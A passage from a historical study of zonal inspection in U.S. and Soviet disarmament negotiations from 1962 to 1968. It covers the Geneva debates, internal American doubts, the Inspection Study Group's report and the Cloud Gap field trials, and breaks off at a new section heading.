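The change made the plan less attractive to a government that relied on secrecy. A list of launching sites in an open zone would now have been a list of working missiles. On the schedule in the table, a state would also have had only 490 missiles in closed zones by the end of Stage I, whereas Sohn's plan would have left all 700 of its remaining missiles there.

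Finkelstein nevertheless thought the American scheme was a promising way to limit how much inspectors learned about strategic sites and to save money. That seems right compared with inspecting the whole country at once, but less clearly so compared with Sohn's original plan.

States would also have had less reason to divide their weapons evenly. A state that put 400 of its 1,000 missiles in one zone would lose 100 in the first round whichever zone its rival chose. Its only risk would be revealing where the rest of the 400 were, though that risk might still persuade a cautious government to spread them out.

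The second plan in Sohn's September 1962 article follows much the same steps as the clause the United States had presented five months earlier. It calls for nationwide cuts and uses zones only for checking.

### How zones entered the American plan

Officials in Washington settled on zonal inspection in little more than a week, just before the Geneva committee first met on 14 March. At the start of March they were still debating which weapons to cut. *Memorandum from Kaysen for the Record, March 1* (Kaysen, 1962) describes a meeting of the Committee of Principals, the senior officials who dealt with arms control. Rusk and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, favoured a 30 per cent cut across the board, while Foster preferred to concentrate on strategic delivery vehicles in the first stage.

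Foster's agency had been studying zones, among other methods, but did not think it was ready to make a specific proposal. In *Memorandum from Wiesner to President Kennedy, March 6*, Wiesner complained that the agency had not indicated when it would be ready. Without mentioning Sohn, he argued that a serious plan needed at least a general concept of inspection that would balance access against disarmament "in some understandable fashion". He may have pressed the point because he had his own 1961 scheme for inspecting area by area.

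Kennedy met his advisers the same day. Foster now described the inspection system as "a zonal random sampling" and estimated that it would need perhaps 2,000 people at first, according to *Memorandum for the Record, March 7* (Taylor, 1962), a note by the president's military adviser. Foster, at least, seems to have had a random choice in mind, although the final wording did not require one. Everyone at the meeting agreed to avoid numbers for the time being. They probably meant the number of inspectors, but the clause that the Americans presented six weeks later contained no numbers at all.

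By 9 March zones were part of the American position, though officials described them with varying confidence. Kaysen wrote in *Memorandum from Kaysen to President Kennedy, March 9* that the United States would offer a zonal system and relate the amount of inspection to the amount of disarmament. Foster recorded a more cautious decision, in which zones were only a possible addition to sampling. Kennedy had authorised American representatives to discuss sampling with the Soviet Union, "perhaps accompanied by progressive zonal techniques".

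The delegation in Geneva then asked urgently for a full outline. Conger (1962) circulated Foster's list of open questions in *Memorandum from Conger to Committee of Principals, April 6*. The list did not mention zones, but it included how to define the cuts, how much production to allow, and whether to offer to destroy some delivery vehicles during the talks. Foster also acknowledged that the plan could be criticized for doing too little about strategic nuclear weapons.

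The Committee of Principals reviewed a late draft on 11 April, and the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* contains no discussion of the zonal clause either. The officials may have already agreed on it, or they may have focused more on the weapons than on the inspection.

One decision that would have affected the inspectors' work was to cut fixed launching pads as well as missiles. Wiesner proposed this because he understood that the Soviet Union had spare missiles for its medium-range pads, so it could have destroyed some of the spares and still fired as many missiles at once as before. Marengo, answering for the Central Intelligence Agency, confirmed this and added that missiles were easier to hide than pads. Rusk accepted the proposal, which would have given inspectors something large and immovable to count in each open zone.

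At the end of the same meeting, Foster reported that the delegation wanted the outline to use "will" instead of "would". He thought the drafting was too far along to make the change, so the zonal clause, like the rest of the outline, describes what states "would" do.

The United States amended the outline on 6 and 8 August 1962 and on 14 August 1963, dates that appear in the full title of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Outline of basic provisions of a treaty on general and complete disarmament* (1965). Stevenson (1962), in *Question of General and Complete Disarmament*, sent the United Nations the original text and the two 1962 amendments, neither of which changed the zonal clause.

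Both would still have affected how the zones worked. The amendment of 6 August prohibited states from testing or producing new types of weapon in Stage I and from expanding their arms factories. Inspectors who found a new type of missile in an open zone could then have reported a violation without counting anything.

The amendment of 8 August changed the rule for moving from one stage to the next. Under the April text, the Security Council would have settled any lasting disagreement about whether states were ready. The new rule required a two-thirds vote of the Control Council, the organisation's governing body, including the votes of both the United States and the Soviet Union. Either power could therefore have blocked Stage II and any zones due to open during it.

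## Soviet objections at Geneva and the Western replies, 1962–1964

Joseph Godber, the British delegate at Geneva, argued that zonal inspection already met the Soviet demand that inspection never run ahead of disarmament, a principle "to which our Soviet colleague attaches so much importance". In April 1962 he told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that inspectors could enter 10 per cent of a state's zones once it had eliminated 10 per cent of its arms, and 20 per cent of the zones once it had eliminated 20 per cent. The other side would choose which zones to inspect.

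Godber then said that if the Soviet delegation disliked zones, it had an obligation to suggest another way round the difficulty. It could not simply repeat that any check on the forces that states kept was espionage, he said, because that left the other delegations "in an impossible position". Zorin had said he was fully prepared to study other governments' proposals, and Godber asked him to study this one. Godber also repeated his earlier, unsuccessful suggestion that the question go to a sub-committee.

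This was a reasonable request, since Zorin had promised firm assurance in the joint statement. But Godber's arithmetic depended on measuring inspection by the number of open zones, and a Soviet delegate could have measured it differently.

### The general objection and the particular ones

On 8 June 1962, seven weeks after presenting the American outline, Dean told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that the United States had proposed progressive zonal inspection to meet Soviet worries about espionage, but had "apparently been unsuccessful so far" (*Final Verbatim Record of the Fifty-Second Meeting*, 1962). He attributed this to Moscow's belief that any international control, as distinct from national control, would let in Western spies.

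Dean was speaking mainly about the nuclear test ban, and his explanation fits that subject better than it fits disarmament. The Soviet Union wanted to rely on detection systems that each country ran itself to monitor tests. But its draft disarmament treaty, which Zorin and Dean attached to the committee's first progress report, would have put international staff in every country, some permanently, to verify that states were reducing or eliminating their arms.

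*Arms Control Agreements* (Wainhouse, Bechhoefer and colleagues, 1968) reports that the Soviet Union repeatedly called the verification of retained armaments an "international system of legalized espionage". E. L. M. Burns, the Canadian delegate, gave a similar account of the Soviet position on 30 July 1962. He recalled Zorin saying that observers would watch the destruction of arms and the disbanding of units at selected sites, but had no right to know how many weapons remained or where (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Sixty-Third Meeting*, 1962). Both accounts are Western, but they agree with what Zorin told the General Assembly's First Committee in 1961.

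All of this applied to any plan for checking retained armaments, with or without zones. A Soviet delegate could have objected more specifically to how the American clause matched percentages, exposed missile sites, required totals for every zone and kept zones open. These four objections are reconstructed from the terms of the clause and from what Western analysts wrote about Soviet secrecy, and are not quotations from Zorin.

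### Checking the weapons a state keeps

The general Soviet objection followed logically from the Soviet draft treaty, which provided for control only to verify each disarmament measure. On that basis, inspectors who went on to search a zone would learn about weapons that the state was entitled to keep. Opening a few zones instead of the whole country would limit the search, but a government that regarded the search as spying would have no reason to accept even a limited one.

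The study by Wainhouse and colleagues, who did the original work under contract with the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, lends the charge some support. They concluded that if the International Disarmament Organization had to give assurance about hidden weapons, it would need to carry out "sophisticated and covert operations" of a kind unusual for international bodies.

Zorin had accepted international control over factories that used to make nuclear delivery vehicles, to prevent "any clandestine resumption of their manufacture". Godber thought this gave him an opening, since Zorin would presumably accept the same principle for other weapons. In a speech of 15 March that Finkelstein quotes, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had already made a similar point, saying he wanted guarantees that nobody could secretly produce aggressive armaments once disarmament had begun.

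These statements show that the Soviet Union would have let inspectors return to closed factories to make sure they stayed closed, as well as watch weapons being destroyed. This was not inconsistent with its refusal to let them confirm that a missile base held 50 missiles or search elsewhere for more. A closed factory contains no missiles and makes a poor target, so opening it reveals little of military value. Opening a working missile base would reveal much more.

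Burns made the better argument that the remaining weapons could still be enough to win a war. He cited an estimate by the Institute for Strategic Studies in London that the Soviet army had about 35,000 tanks. A 30 per cent cut would leave 24,500, which he reckoned was enough for about 60 tank divisions. Under the Soviet plan, inspectors would have watched 10,500 tanks being eliminated but had no right to see the rest. If 30 per cent of the zones had been open and the tanks spread evenly, inspectors could have counted about 7,350 of the remaining tanks.

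The Soviet plan also included a percentage cut, of 30 per cent in conventional arms, so it needed such a count as much as the American plan did. The West was therefore right on the principle, but it is harder to say whether zones were a fair way to apply it.

### Matching the percentages

Godber's percentages match only when averaged across the whole country. In the earlier example of 1,000 missiles in 20 zones, the state has given up only a tenth of the missiles in the first two zones it opens, but it has accepted inspection everywhere in them. A Soviet delegate could say that if inspection must not exceed disarmament, the American plan breaks that rule in every zone opened.

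Godber was right that the national figures match in one important way. After a 10 per cent cut, the inspectors would know the positions of 90 of the 900 remaining missiles, which is also 10 per cent. The two percentages would stay equal at every later step, as long as the state spreads its missiles evenly and opens zones at the rate it cuts weapons.

But inspectors would also have watched the state destroy 100 missiles at the depots. If those count too, they would have seen 190 of the original 1,000 missiles in return for a cut of 100. If x is again the fraction of missiles given up and of zones opened, inspectors would have seen x of the original force at the depots and x(1 − x) in the open zones, or 2x − x² in total. That is 51 per cent of the original force after the 30 per cent cut of Stage I, and about 88 per cent after Stage II, when the cut reaches 65 per cent.

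The right measure depends on why a government cares about the ratio. Godber's 10 per cent is the relevant figure for a government that wants to protect its secrets, because it can ignore the missiles it has burned, which nobody will ever attack. A government that takes the Soviet slogan literally, and so wants control to cover only disarmament, will regard all 90 of the other missiles as excess. Neither measure includes the inspectors at declared arms factories.

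Sohn's original plan would have met the Soviet objection better, because it would have cleared each open zone of weapons. The share of disarmament would then have matched the share of inspection, both inside the zone and across the country.

### Missile sites in the open zones

Finkelstein's point that a list of launching sites is also a list of targets mattered most to the side with fewer missiles. Suppose the United States starts with 1,000 missiles and the Soviet Union with 200, and both spread them evenly over 20 zones. The numbers are invented, but the Soviet Union was in fact far behind. If both sides cut their missiles and open their zones at the same rate, the Soviet position develops like this:

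| End of | American missiles left | Soviet missiles left | Soviet missiles in open zones | Soviet missiles in closed zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage I, first year | 900 | 180 | 18 | 162 |
| Stage I, third year | 700 | 140 | 42 | 98 |
| Stage II | 350 | 70 | about 45 | about 25 |

The United States starts with five missiles for every Soviet missile whose position the inspectors have not disclosed, and has about 14 by the end of Stage II. The ratio is 5/(1 − x), so it gets worse for the Soviet Union with every cut, even though both sides disarm at the same rate. Zones do much less harm to the stronger side, because at the end of Stage II the United States still has about 122 missiles in closed zones, more than the entire Soviet force of 70.

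Submarines might have made the imbalance worse. The American clause divided only each state's territory into zones, so a submarine on patrol in the Atlantic would have been outside all of them. Inspectors could not have revealed its position, and this would have favoured whichever side kept more of its missiles at sea.

Both governments had accepted that neither side should gain a military advantage at any stage, and the Soviet draft treaty repeated this. A Soviet delegate could have said that identical percentages broke the rule when one side was much weaker.

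Dean replied, in effect, that Moscow had less to lose than it thought. He told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that he disagreed with the Soviet view of how much secrecy the country still had, and that he imagined neither power was keeping very much from the rest of the world. If he was right, opening a zone would have exposed few Soviet secrets. But the United States would also have learned little about missiles at known sites, and the main benefit would have been the chance to find undeclared ones. Dean was probably right about large fixed installations, which Finkelstein expected satellites to detect well, but he had less reason to be confident about anything small or mobile.

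Twenty-five hidden missiles with thermonuclear warheads might still have deterred almost anyone, but the Soviet Union would have had to rely on them for its safety while its rival still had 350. A few mechanical failures or good satellite photographs could have reduced the 25 further.

This was a sound objection to opening zones at the same rate as the cuts while one side was far ahead, but a weaker one to zones in general. The parties could have opened fewer zones at first, or adopted Sohn's November 1962 proposal, under which inspectors would enter a zone only after both sides had come down to an agreed minimum there.

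### Totals for every zone

The American clause would have imposed one form of control, declared totals, on every zone before any disarmament, including the zones that would stay closed for years. If one Soviet zone held 60 missiles and the next held none, the United States would know where to point its satellites. A large tank total in a border zone would reveal something about Soviet war plans.

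A state could have limited the damage by drawing its zone boundaries carefully. If each of the 20 zones held 50 missiles, a rival would learn no more about their location from the zone totals than from dividing the overall total of 1,000 by 20. But, as with Sohn's zones, boundaries that divide the missiles evenly may leave the warships or bombers very unevenly divided.

With 100 zones instead of 20, each Soviet zone would have been only slightly larger than the island of Great Britain. More zones would have let the parties match inspection coverage more exactly to the cuts, as Godber wanted, but the declarations would have revealed more about where the weapons were.

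The Soviet Union accepted some declarations. Its draft treaty required states to give the disarmament organisation information about their forces, armaments, military production and military spending, as far as each stage required it. The extra disclosure required by zones was therefore the breakdown by region, which seems modest with 20 large zones.

The national total was probably more sensitive. Adding up the figures for each zone would have shown on the first day how many missiles the Soviet Union had, and so whether Zorin was right to say it was ahead. Opening the zones one at a time would not have delayed this. The United States could fairly have answered that neither side can judge a reduction without knowing the starting number, but the Soviet government, whose deterrent depended partly on exaggeration, would not have welcomed that answer.

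### What happens if the treaty collapses

If the treaty broke down, a state could replace the missiles it had destroyed more easily than it could hide the ones its rival had located. Suppose this happened at the end of Stage I, with six of the 20 zones open. Each side in the original example would have destroyed 300 missiles and kept 700, and its rival would know the positions of 210 of those. Both could start building missiles again, since the United States wanted states to dismantle their arms industries only gradually. To hide the 210 missiles again, a state would have to move them to new sites, and for large missiles on fixed launching pads that would mean building new pads.

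Wainhouse and colleagues thought the treaty would probably collapse if a major military power withdrew, and that nobody could in practice impose sanctions on such a power. The treaty could also have stalled without a withdrawal if either power had vetoed the move to Stage II. The six zones would then have stayed open to inspection with no further arms cuts in prospect.

Closing each zone after its inspection would not have helped much, because the inspectors would already have seen the missile sites.

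Zonal inspection would still have limited this loss more than a right to inspect every retained weapon at once. If the treaty had failed after a year, inspectors would have known the positions of 90 missiles under the zonal plan and 900 under nationwide inspection. The exposure would have been smallest at the beginning, when the two governments had the least reason to trust each other. By the end of Stage II, they would have had at least six years to see whether the treaty worked. The objection is therefore fairly weak for the first few zones and much stronger for the later ones, especially if the side with fewer missiles also depended more on hiding them.

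### Partial inspection and partial assurance

In May 1955 the Soviet Union conceded that inspectors could miss secret bomb-making, and used this as an argument against inspection. According to *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965), it said that states could not yet open the industries on which their security depended, and that an agreement claiming to provide for this would create "a false sense of security". The next day the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, said, "It is possible to have controllers, but not to exert control."

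The argument was about nuclear weapons, but it can also be used against zonal inspection. After the first year, inspectors would have searched a tenth of the country and would have had no observations of their own from the rest. A sceptical Soviet delegate could have asked why his government should give up secrets for so little assurance.

Western analysts such as Wainhouse and colleagues also found it hard to see how the disarmament organisation could give the assurance Washington wanted without complete access to the countries concerned. They described zonal inspection as part of the American effort to avoid needing such access. The United States said it would accept spot and random checks for hidden weapons in a fairly small part of a country, and that it was asking for "reasonable or adequate assurance, not foolproof assurance".

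Dean applied the same standard to nuclear tests, where he wanted a cheating state to run a serious risk of discovery. By that standard, searching two zones out of 20 can be useful if the cheating state does not know in advance which two will be searched. Bulganin's objection shows that inspectors could miss something, which the Americans had already admitted. It is also at least as good an argument for more inspection as for less, so it was hard to reconcile with the Soviet refusal to allow any search.

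### The non-aligned delegates

When the committee discussed the first stage in late July and early August 1962, the eight non-aligned members mostly asked both powers to be more flexible and tried to turn attention to nuclear tests. They might instead have broken the deadlock by backing one side or suggesting their own compromise.

Arthur Lall of India spoke on 30 July, the same day as Burns. He was struck by how differently Dean and Zorin had pictured the world after the first stage of the Soviet plan, and said that if he had seen the two pictures in a gallery, he would have bought neither. He blamed the difference on distrust and offered the non-aligned countries' help in correcting both sides' views. He agreed with Dean that the Soviet Union should move towards the American position, provided that the United States also moved towards the Soviet one.

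Lall's specific suggestions had little to do with inspection. He wanted to leave the length of the first stage open for the moment, include nuclear weapons in it, and commit states to go on to the second stage without interruption. That commitment would have given a state that had opened six zones less reason to fear that disarmament would stop there, but it would not have prevented a major power from withdrawing.

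Alva Myrdal of Sweden made more detailed proposals about verification, though for a test ban. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Sixty-Fourth Meeting* (1962) contains her survey of the scientific stations already recording earthquakes, weather and radioactivity. About 200 seismic stations were operating, and within six weeks of France's underground test in the Sahara on 1 May, 65 stations had reported it. Myrdal suggested improving these networks and adding a centre to process their data. For comparison, she cited an estimate that an international seismological centre would cost about $250,000 to set up and no more than $500,000 a year to run. Dean had estimated that an international control system for a test ban would cost $2.5 billion to install and $500 million a year.

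Zorin was polite about the idea and particularly liked the suggestion that the stations' staff should remain national scientists without a special international role. But he said that the committee could not avoid the political dispute over whether on-site inspection was necessary. His reaction suggests that Moscow found verification easier to accept when no foreign inspectors were involved. This did little to help the zonal plan, which would have required inspection in person because seismographs cannot detect a missile in storage.

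Luis Padilla Nervo of Mexico doubted that the committee should be spending so much time on general disarmament. He said it might negotiate for months or years, but he did not believe it would make any progress on other disarmament problems while the nuclear powers continued testing. He too wanted a test ban first, and was willing to begin by banning atmospheric tests if the powers could not agree on how to detect underground ones.

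### A limited Soviet counter-offer

On 27 July, Zorin said that a "fairly extensive control network" would exist from the first stage and that nobody would be able to hide preparations for war. Burns wondered whether Moscow had changed its mind about inspection, and on 30 July he asked whether inspectors could now look at the forces that remained. Zorin had said that the network would supervise the elimination of delivery vehicles and the reduction of forces and armaments. This was the existing Soviet position, which suggests that Moscow had not changed its mind.

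On 1 August Zorin was still calling for the destruction of all nuclear delivery vehicles in the first stage, which he defended as the quickest way to remove the threat of nuclear attack. The Soviet Union later proposed that it and the United States each keep a small number of intercontinental, anti-missile and anti-aircraft missiles on their own territory until the end of the third stage. Wainhouse and colleagues report that Moscow would agree to international "control over the remaining missiles at the launching pads" if the West accepted this plan. They call this the one Soviet concession on verifying retained armaments.

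It was a significant concession in principle. Inspectors would have counted weapons that a state was entitled to keep, a practice Zorin had previously called espionage. They would also have learned where all the declared missiles were, whereas the American plan would have disclosed only those in open zones. Moscow was evidently willing to tolerate the exposure of launching sites in some circumstances.

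The concession makes sense if the main Soviet concern was how many missiles the other side would have left. If both powers keep 50 missiles, each knows where the other's are but cannot be sure of destroying them all with its own 50. Under the American plan, the United States in the earlier example would know the positions of 42 Soviet missiles at the end of Stage I and would have 700 missiles to attack them with.

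The offer did not fully answer Godber, however. The Soviet Union never said how many missiles each side should keep, and it made inspection conditional on the West accepting its plan to eliminate the rest in the first stage. More seriously, inspectors at the launching pads would see only the missiles a state chose to put there, and the offer did not let them search elsewhere for a hidden reserve.

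Combining the two plans might have helped, because inspectors could have counted a small agreed force at its launching pads and opened zones only to look for weapons elsewhere. With few declared missiles left to protect, each side would have had less to fear from opening zones. The United States would still have had to accept much deeper cuts at the start than it wanted, so the dispute would have moved from inspection back to the size and timing of the cuts.

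### The turn to partial measures

The committee had little time to work out such a compromise. By 1 June 1962 it had held 46 plenary meetings on the treaty texts, the test ban and other subjects. In July it adopted a list of twelve topics for the first stage alone. Padilla Nervo calculated that the fourteen plenary meetings planned for August would allow only one per topic. He also complained that delegates were repeating long speeches instead of correcting draft articles.

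The two powers made more progress when they avoided inspection inside each other's territory. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They left out underground tests because Washington and Moscow could not agree whether inspectors needed to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Clemens and Griffiths nevertheless write that the Soviet position in the Geneva committee hardened during 1962–1964.

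American policy moved in a similar direction. In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson asked the committee to consider a freeze on the number and characteristics of strategic nuclear delivery vehicles, and the United States proposed to halt the production of fissionable material for weapons. Foster argued, in part, that the freeze would need less inspection than a programme limiting all major armaments. The United States, which in 1962 had tried to make inspection of a very broad treaty more acceptable by dividing territory into zones, was now trying to narrow the treaty so that there would be less to inspect.

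Even a freeze would have required some inspection of undeclared places. Wainhouse and colleagues estimated that an inspection organisation for one country with 100 declared factories would need between 755 and 1,970 people, depending on how many shifts the factories worked and who provided transport and other support. Inspectors would watch production at the declared factories, while teams from a separate pool would visit suspected undeclared ones. Foster had thought a zonal system might initially need 2,000 people, which is close to the upper figure, although the two estimates covered different tasks.

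By 1968 the committee had spent several years discussing limited agreements almost exclusively, rather than general and complete disarmament. Most of the limited proposals were the same as, or very similar to, measures in Stage I of the two 1962 plans. Wainhouse and colleagues warned that if governments accepted several of them together, they might need a verification system very like the one they had failed to agree on for Stage I.

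## Doubts inside the United States government, 1962

While Soviet delegates at Geneva were calling the inspection of retained armaments espionage, the American military doubted that zonal inspection would find enough. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1962), the country's senior officers, gave their opinion in a top-secret memorandum to McNamara, JCSM-389-62. Paul Nitze's office in the Defense Department had asked for their views on 17 April, the day before Dean presented the outline, and again on 8 May, so the chiefs answered only after the United States had offered zones to the Soviet Union.

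### A team loyal to one side

Like McCloy in 1961, the chiefs believed that disarmament would be dangerous unless someone verified the weapons that states kept. They thought only unhampered inspection could do this, and that Soviet hostility to inspection did not justify accepting less. They saw "no evidence that the zonal inspection system as presently conceived" would meet American security requirements.

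The chiefs wrote that the system might work if a well-trained team could inspect any zone quickly and without obstruction, and if the team was "fully loyal to the side desiring this inspection". The outline partly met these conditions by promising inspectors free and unimpeded access to whatever was relevant, but it set no deadline for their arrival. If the chiefs also meant that inspectors should be able to enter any zone at any time, they were asking Washington to withdraw its main concession to Moscow, opening the zones gradually.

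Loyalty was the hardest condition to meet, because the inspectors would work for the International Disarmament Organization. The chiefs had "grave misgivings" about this and cited the failure of international control bodies in Korea, Vietnam and Laos. Swedish, Swiss, Polish and Czechoslovak officers had supervised the Korean armistice of 1953, and Indian, Canadian and Polish commissioners had supervised the 1954 settlements in Vietnam and Laos. In each body, members from communist states could obstruct an inquiry into their allies. Moscow also wanted communist, Western and neutral states to share control of the disarmament organisation.

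This was a reasonable worry, but the chiefs' remedy would have made the plan much harder for the Soviet Union to accept. An American team that answered to Washington and could search a Soviet zone at short notice would have been close to what the Soviet government meant by spies. The United States would also have had to admit a Soviet team on the same terms.

Both governments had accepted inspection by rivals once before. Baker, Hart and Doherty (1983) point out in *An Assessment of the Utility of On-Site Inspection for INF Treaty* that the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 lets member states send their own observers to any station on the continent. But neither side had missiles to hide there, and they note that Antarctica's unusual conditions limit its value as a precedent.

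The chiefs also worried about the direction of the negotiations. They complained of continuing pressure since late 1961 to cut American nuclear forces separately from everything else, which would reduce "the major military advantage we now enjoy". They wanted to treat the first phase of any agreement as a trial period, in which Soviet good faith, rather than a fixed timetable of three yearly cuts, would determine how quickly the United States went on disarming.

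Some senators wanted more certainty than American negotiators were promising. In September 1962 John Stennis of Mississippi began closed hearings, published with deletions as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Arms Control and Disarmament* (1962). He wanted to know whether technology could yet ensure "rigid and foolproof enforcement" of an agreement. The United States was asking the Soviet Union only for reasonable or adequate assurance, so a plan agreed at Geneva might still have failed in the Senate.

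Foster told the senators that there had been considerable scepticism about whether an international organisation could recruit and train enough staff for the control system in earlier test-ban proposals. Better long-range detection had since partly solved the problem by allowing the government to propose fewer stations and let citizens of the host country run them under international supervision. This solution would not have worked for zonal inspection, because the United States could hardly rely on Soviet citizens to search a Soviet zone for hidden missiles.

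### The Inspection Study Group

On 31 August 1962, after the United States had been defending zonal inspection at Geneva for four months, Foster sent the White House a secret report by the Inspection Study Group, which he had headed. Its members came from the Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission, the CIA and the office of the president's science adviser, according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history of its work under President Johnson. Foster told McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, that nobody had yet investigated inspection so thoroughly. But he called the report "but a beginning" and its estimate of how much inspection a zonal system might require "only illustrative".

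The group was more optimistic than the chiefs. It thought existing technology could support an inspection system, but was struck by how little anyone knew about the performance of the equipment and methods. It suspected that its own proposals overlapped and were often more thorough than necessary.

The group described zonal inspection as "itself a form of sampling", but added in a footnote that it had not studied the technical problem of statistical sampling. This was a serious omission, because Foster had described the system to Kennedy in March as zonal random sampling. Although its study was the most thorough American one so far, the group did not calculate how many zones inspectors would have to open to have a given chance of catching a violation.

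The group did suggest that inspectors could save effort inside a zone by concentrating on what it called critical components. These were the items, production stages or people without which a state could not make or distribute a weapon. For example, inspectors might watch the few workshops able to build missile guidance systems instead of every factory that made metal tubes.

But the group insisted that a treaty should never restrict inspectors to such places, because a state could then build guidance systems somewhere the treaty did not mention. It said inspectors should have the right to look everywhere and decide for themselves where to spend their time. Such a broad right would have made the system harder to evade, but Moscow would have been less likely to accept it.

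### The race to seal a zone

Watching transport would need by far the most inspectors and account for most of the staff costs, because the group wanted to detect enough illegal movement out of a zone to deter a state from trying it. The delay between announcing a zone and sealing it makes this harder, because the state can move weapons out until inspectors reach the boundary. Inspectors cannot take up posts there in advance without revealing which zone they are about to search, and the group had ruled out guarding every boundary in the country.

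A rough calculation of the problem's size assumes that the Soviet Union's 22.4 million square kilometres form a grid of equal square zones and that trucks average 50 kilometres an hour.

| Number of zones | Boundary of one interior zone | All boundaries between zones | Share of a zone within three hours' drive of its boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4,200 km | 33,000 km | 49% |
| 100 | 1,900 km | 85,000 km | 87% |

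Guarding all the boundaries means covering about eight times the perimeter of a single zone if there are 20 zones, and about 45 times if there are 100. Guarding only the chosen zone eliminates the need for most of those inspectors, but if the inspectors take three hours to arrive, trucks can escape from about half of a large zone and most of a small one. Godber's matching of percentages would have been most exact with many small zones, but these are also the quickest to empty.

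Real roads are slower and less direct than this, and a large missile is not easy to load. But a state that meant to cheat could keep its hidden missiles on trucks or store them close to a boundary.

The group thought careful planning could shorten the delay. It also suggested assigning the whole inspection force to the boundary at first, then moving people to their regular duties once they had sealed the zone. Its proposed halt to outbound traffic would have made aerial surveillance much more useful in the meantime. Aircraft crews could not see inside a truck, but any truck leaving the zone during the halt would have been breaking the rules, whatever it carried.

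Even during a halt, cloud or darkness could have hidden a convoy, and the government under inspection would have had to stop its own trains and trucks across a very large area. The group made it a research priority to find ways of watching traffic with fewer people.

The group made its estimate for what it called "zonal disarmament". If it meant Sohn's original plan, the American clause would have eased the problem somewhat. Sohn's plan gave a state a reason to move every weapon out of the chosen zone, but under the American clause it would need to move only the undeclared ones. Inspectors would have had fewer trucks to catch, but those trucks would have carried the weapons they were looking for.

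### Boundaries and declarations

Dulles had worried about gerrymandering in 1958, when diplomats were proposing to fix the zones by treaty. The risk was different in 1962, because each state would draw its own zones. The Inspection Study Group wanted zone-design rules that would balance the danger of gerrymandering against the needs of "efficient and secure inspection".

A state could draw a zone boundary through a forest where it had hidden missiles, so that it could move them into the next zone within minutes, or through an industrial region with hundreds of roads, which inspectors would struggle to watch. Inspectors would prefer boundaries along rivers and mountain ranges, which have few crossings to guard. But these boundaries may divide a country's forces very unevenly, which would make choosing between the zones less fair.

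The group also expected problems with the names states used for their weapons. It said the Soviet Union had evaded the purpose of earlier declarations to international organisations by using its own designations for equipment, which nobody could match with those in general use. This mattered because the American outline would have cut each type of weapon separately. If a state declared 50 missiles under an unfamiliar name, inspectors who found a missile in a shed might not be able to tell whether it was one of the 50. The group proposed requiring states to give every designation for an item, its specifications, and its location by place name and geographic coordinates.

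### What intelligence could count

American intelligence could already check part of a Soviet declaration without inspecting any zones. The group thought it could probably assess the figures for strategic aircraft, fixed missile launching sites, anti-missile installations and major surface ships. It could also judge the number of missile submarines and how many launchers they carried. It was much less able to assess how many missiles the Soviet Union had, including those aboard submarines, or its mobile launchers on land.

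Intelligence was therefore least reliable for some of the weapons that a state could most easily move out of a zone. Aircraft, satellites and inspectors who arrived a day late could all find a concrete launching pad, but they might all miss a spare missile on a trailer. So the group recommended inspecting fixed launching sites as well as missiles, as Wiesner had urged in April.

Good intelligence could help inspectors decide where to look, though the group did not think it would necessarily justify having fewer of them. Analysts might compare their information with a list of warning signs, such as new guard posts, unusual rail traffic and housing for technicians in a remote area. None of these would prove much alone, but together they could justify a visit. The United States would have to use this intelligence without exposing its sources. That would be harder if the inspectors belonged to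 an international body with communist members, so the chiefs' demand for a loyal team had some practical basis.

### Field trials, 1963–1968

The group's main recommendation was to take inspection equipment "off the shelf, into the field" and test it. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the Defense Department set up a joint programme, Project Cloud Gap, the same year. Its first trial ran at Fort Hood, an army base in Texas, from October 1963 to March 1964. According to the agency, four-man teams counted armoured vehicles with a fairly high degree of freedom, and the organisers used the experience to write a manual for resident inspectors.

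Later trials were more complicated. In 1966 inspectors made intermittent visits to five army installations to check the size of the forces there, working on the ground, from the air or both. Another trial covered four air bases and twelve other airfields, and added unattended sensors and visits to undeclared sites. These trials closely resembled the work inspectors would have done once a zone was open.

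The trial most relevant to sealing a zone took place in April and May 1964. Inspectors watched a large movement of troops and supplies from seven ground posts, 41 reconnaissance flights, and some light aircraft and helicopters. The organisers placed teams at transport centres and airfields and along an arbitrary border. But the army moved openly and in nearly ideal conditions, so the trial could show only whether inspectors noticed unconcealed traffic.

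Britain joined the United States for a much larger trial in 1968, later named Exercise First Look. Lord Chalfont, a Foreign Office minister, announced it in the House of Lords in April 1967 (Hansard, 1967). British forces in southern England would represent an army and air force under treaty limits and try to deceive teams acting as international inspectors. Chalfont hoped to show sceptics that cheating was "extremely difficult", though the exercise had not yet tested this. When peers asked about inviting Soviet observers, he said that Britain had not told Moscow in advance.

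The teams worked around Salisbury Plain. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, several inspection subsystems each covered the whole area independently, using different combinations of ground observation, aerial reconnaissance and unmanned sensors. The earlier American trials had tested only individual inspection functions, so this was the nearest equivalent to searching a zone. Fred Mulley, another Foreign Office minister, told the Commons that October that observers had come from NATO and from countries on the Geneva committee, but that it was too soon to draw conclusions (Hansard, 1968). The detailed results are in the Agency's *Report on field test 15 'Exercise First Look'* (1969).

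In its history, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency says these trials produced the first "quantitative, rather than subjective" measurements of inspection methods, but it gives no detection rates. The agency classified many of the final reports. The history also does not describe any trial in which inspectors had to seal a zone after a surprise announcement, although the study group had called watching transport a critical part of inspection.

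Cloud Gap's planners first designed tests for general and complete disarmament, but by the end of 1963 the agency was shifting its attention to smaller agreements. Congress made the Defense Department withdraw in 1967, and the agency carried on with its own division.

The agency had at first assumed that inspectors on the ground would have to provide all the assurance a treaty needed. Its studies generally found that this would require inspection so intrusive that governments might never accept it. Later studies relied more on what each side could learn for itself. By the late 1960s, as Baker and colleagues recount, each side could learn a great deal from satellites.

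## What inspecting a sample of zones can detect

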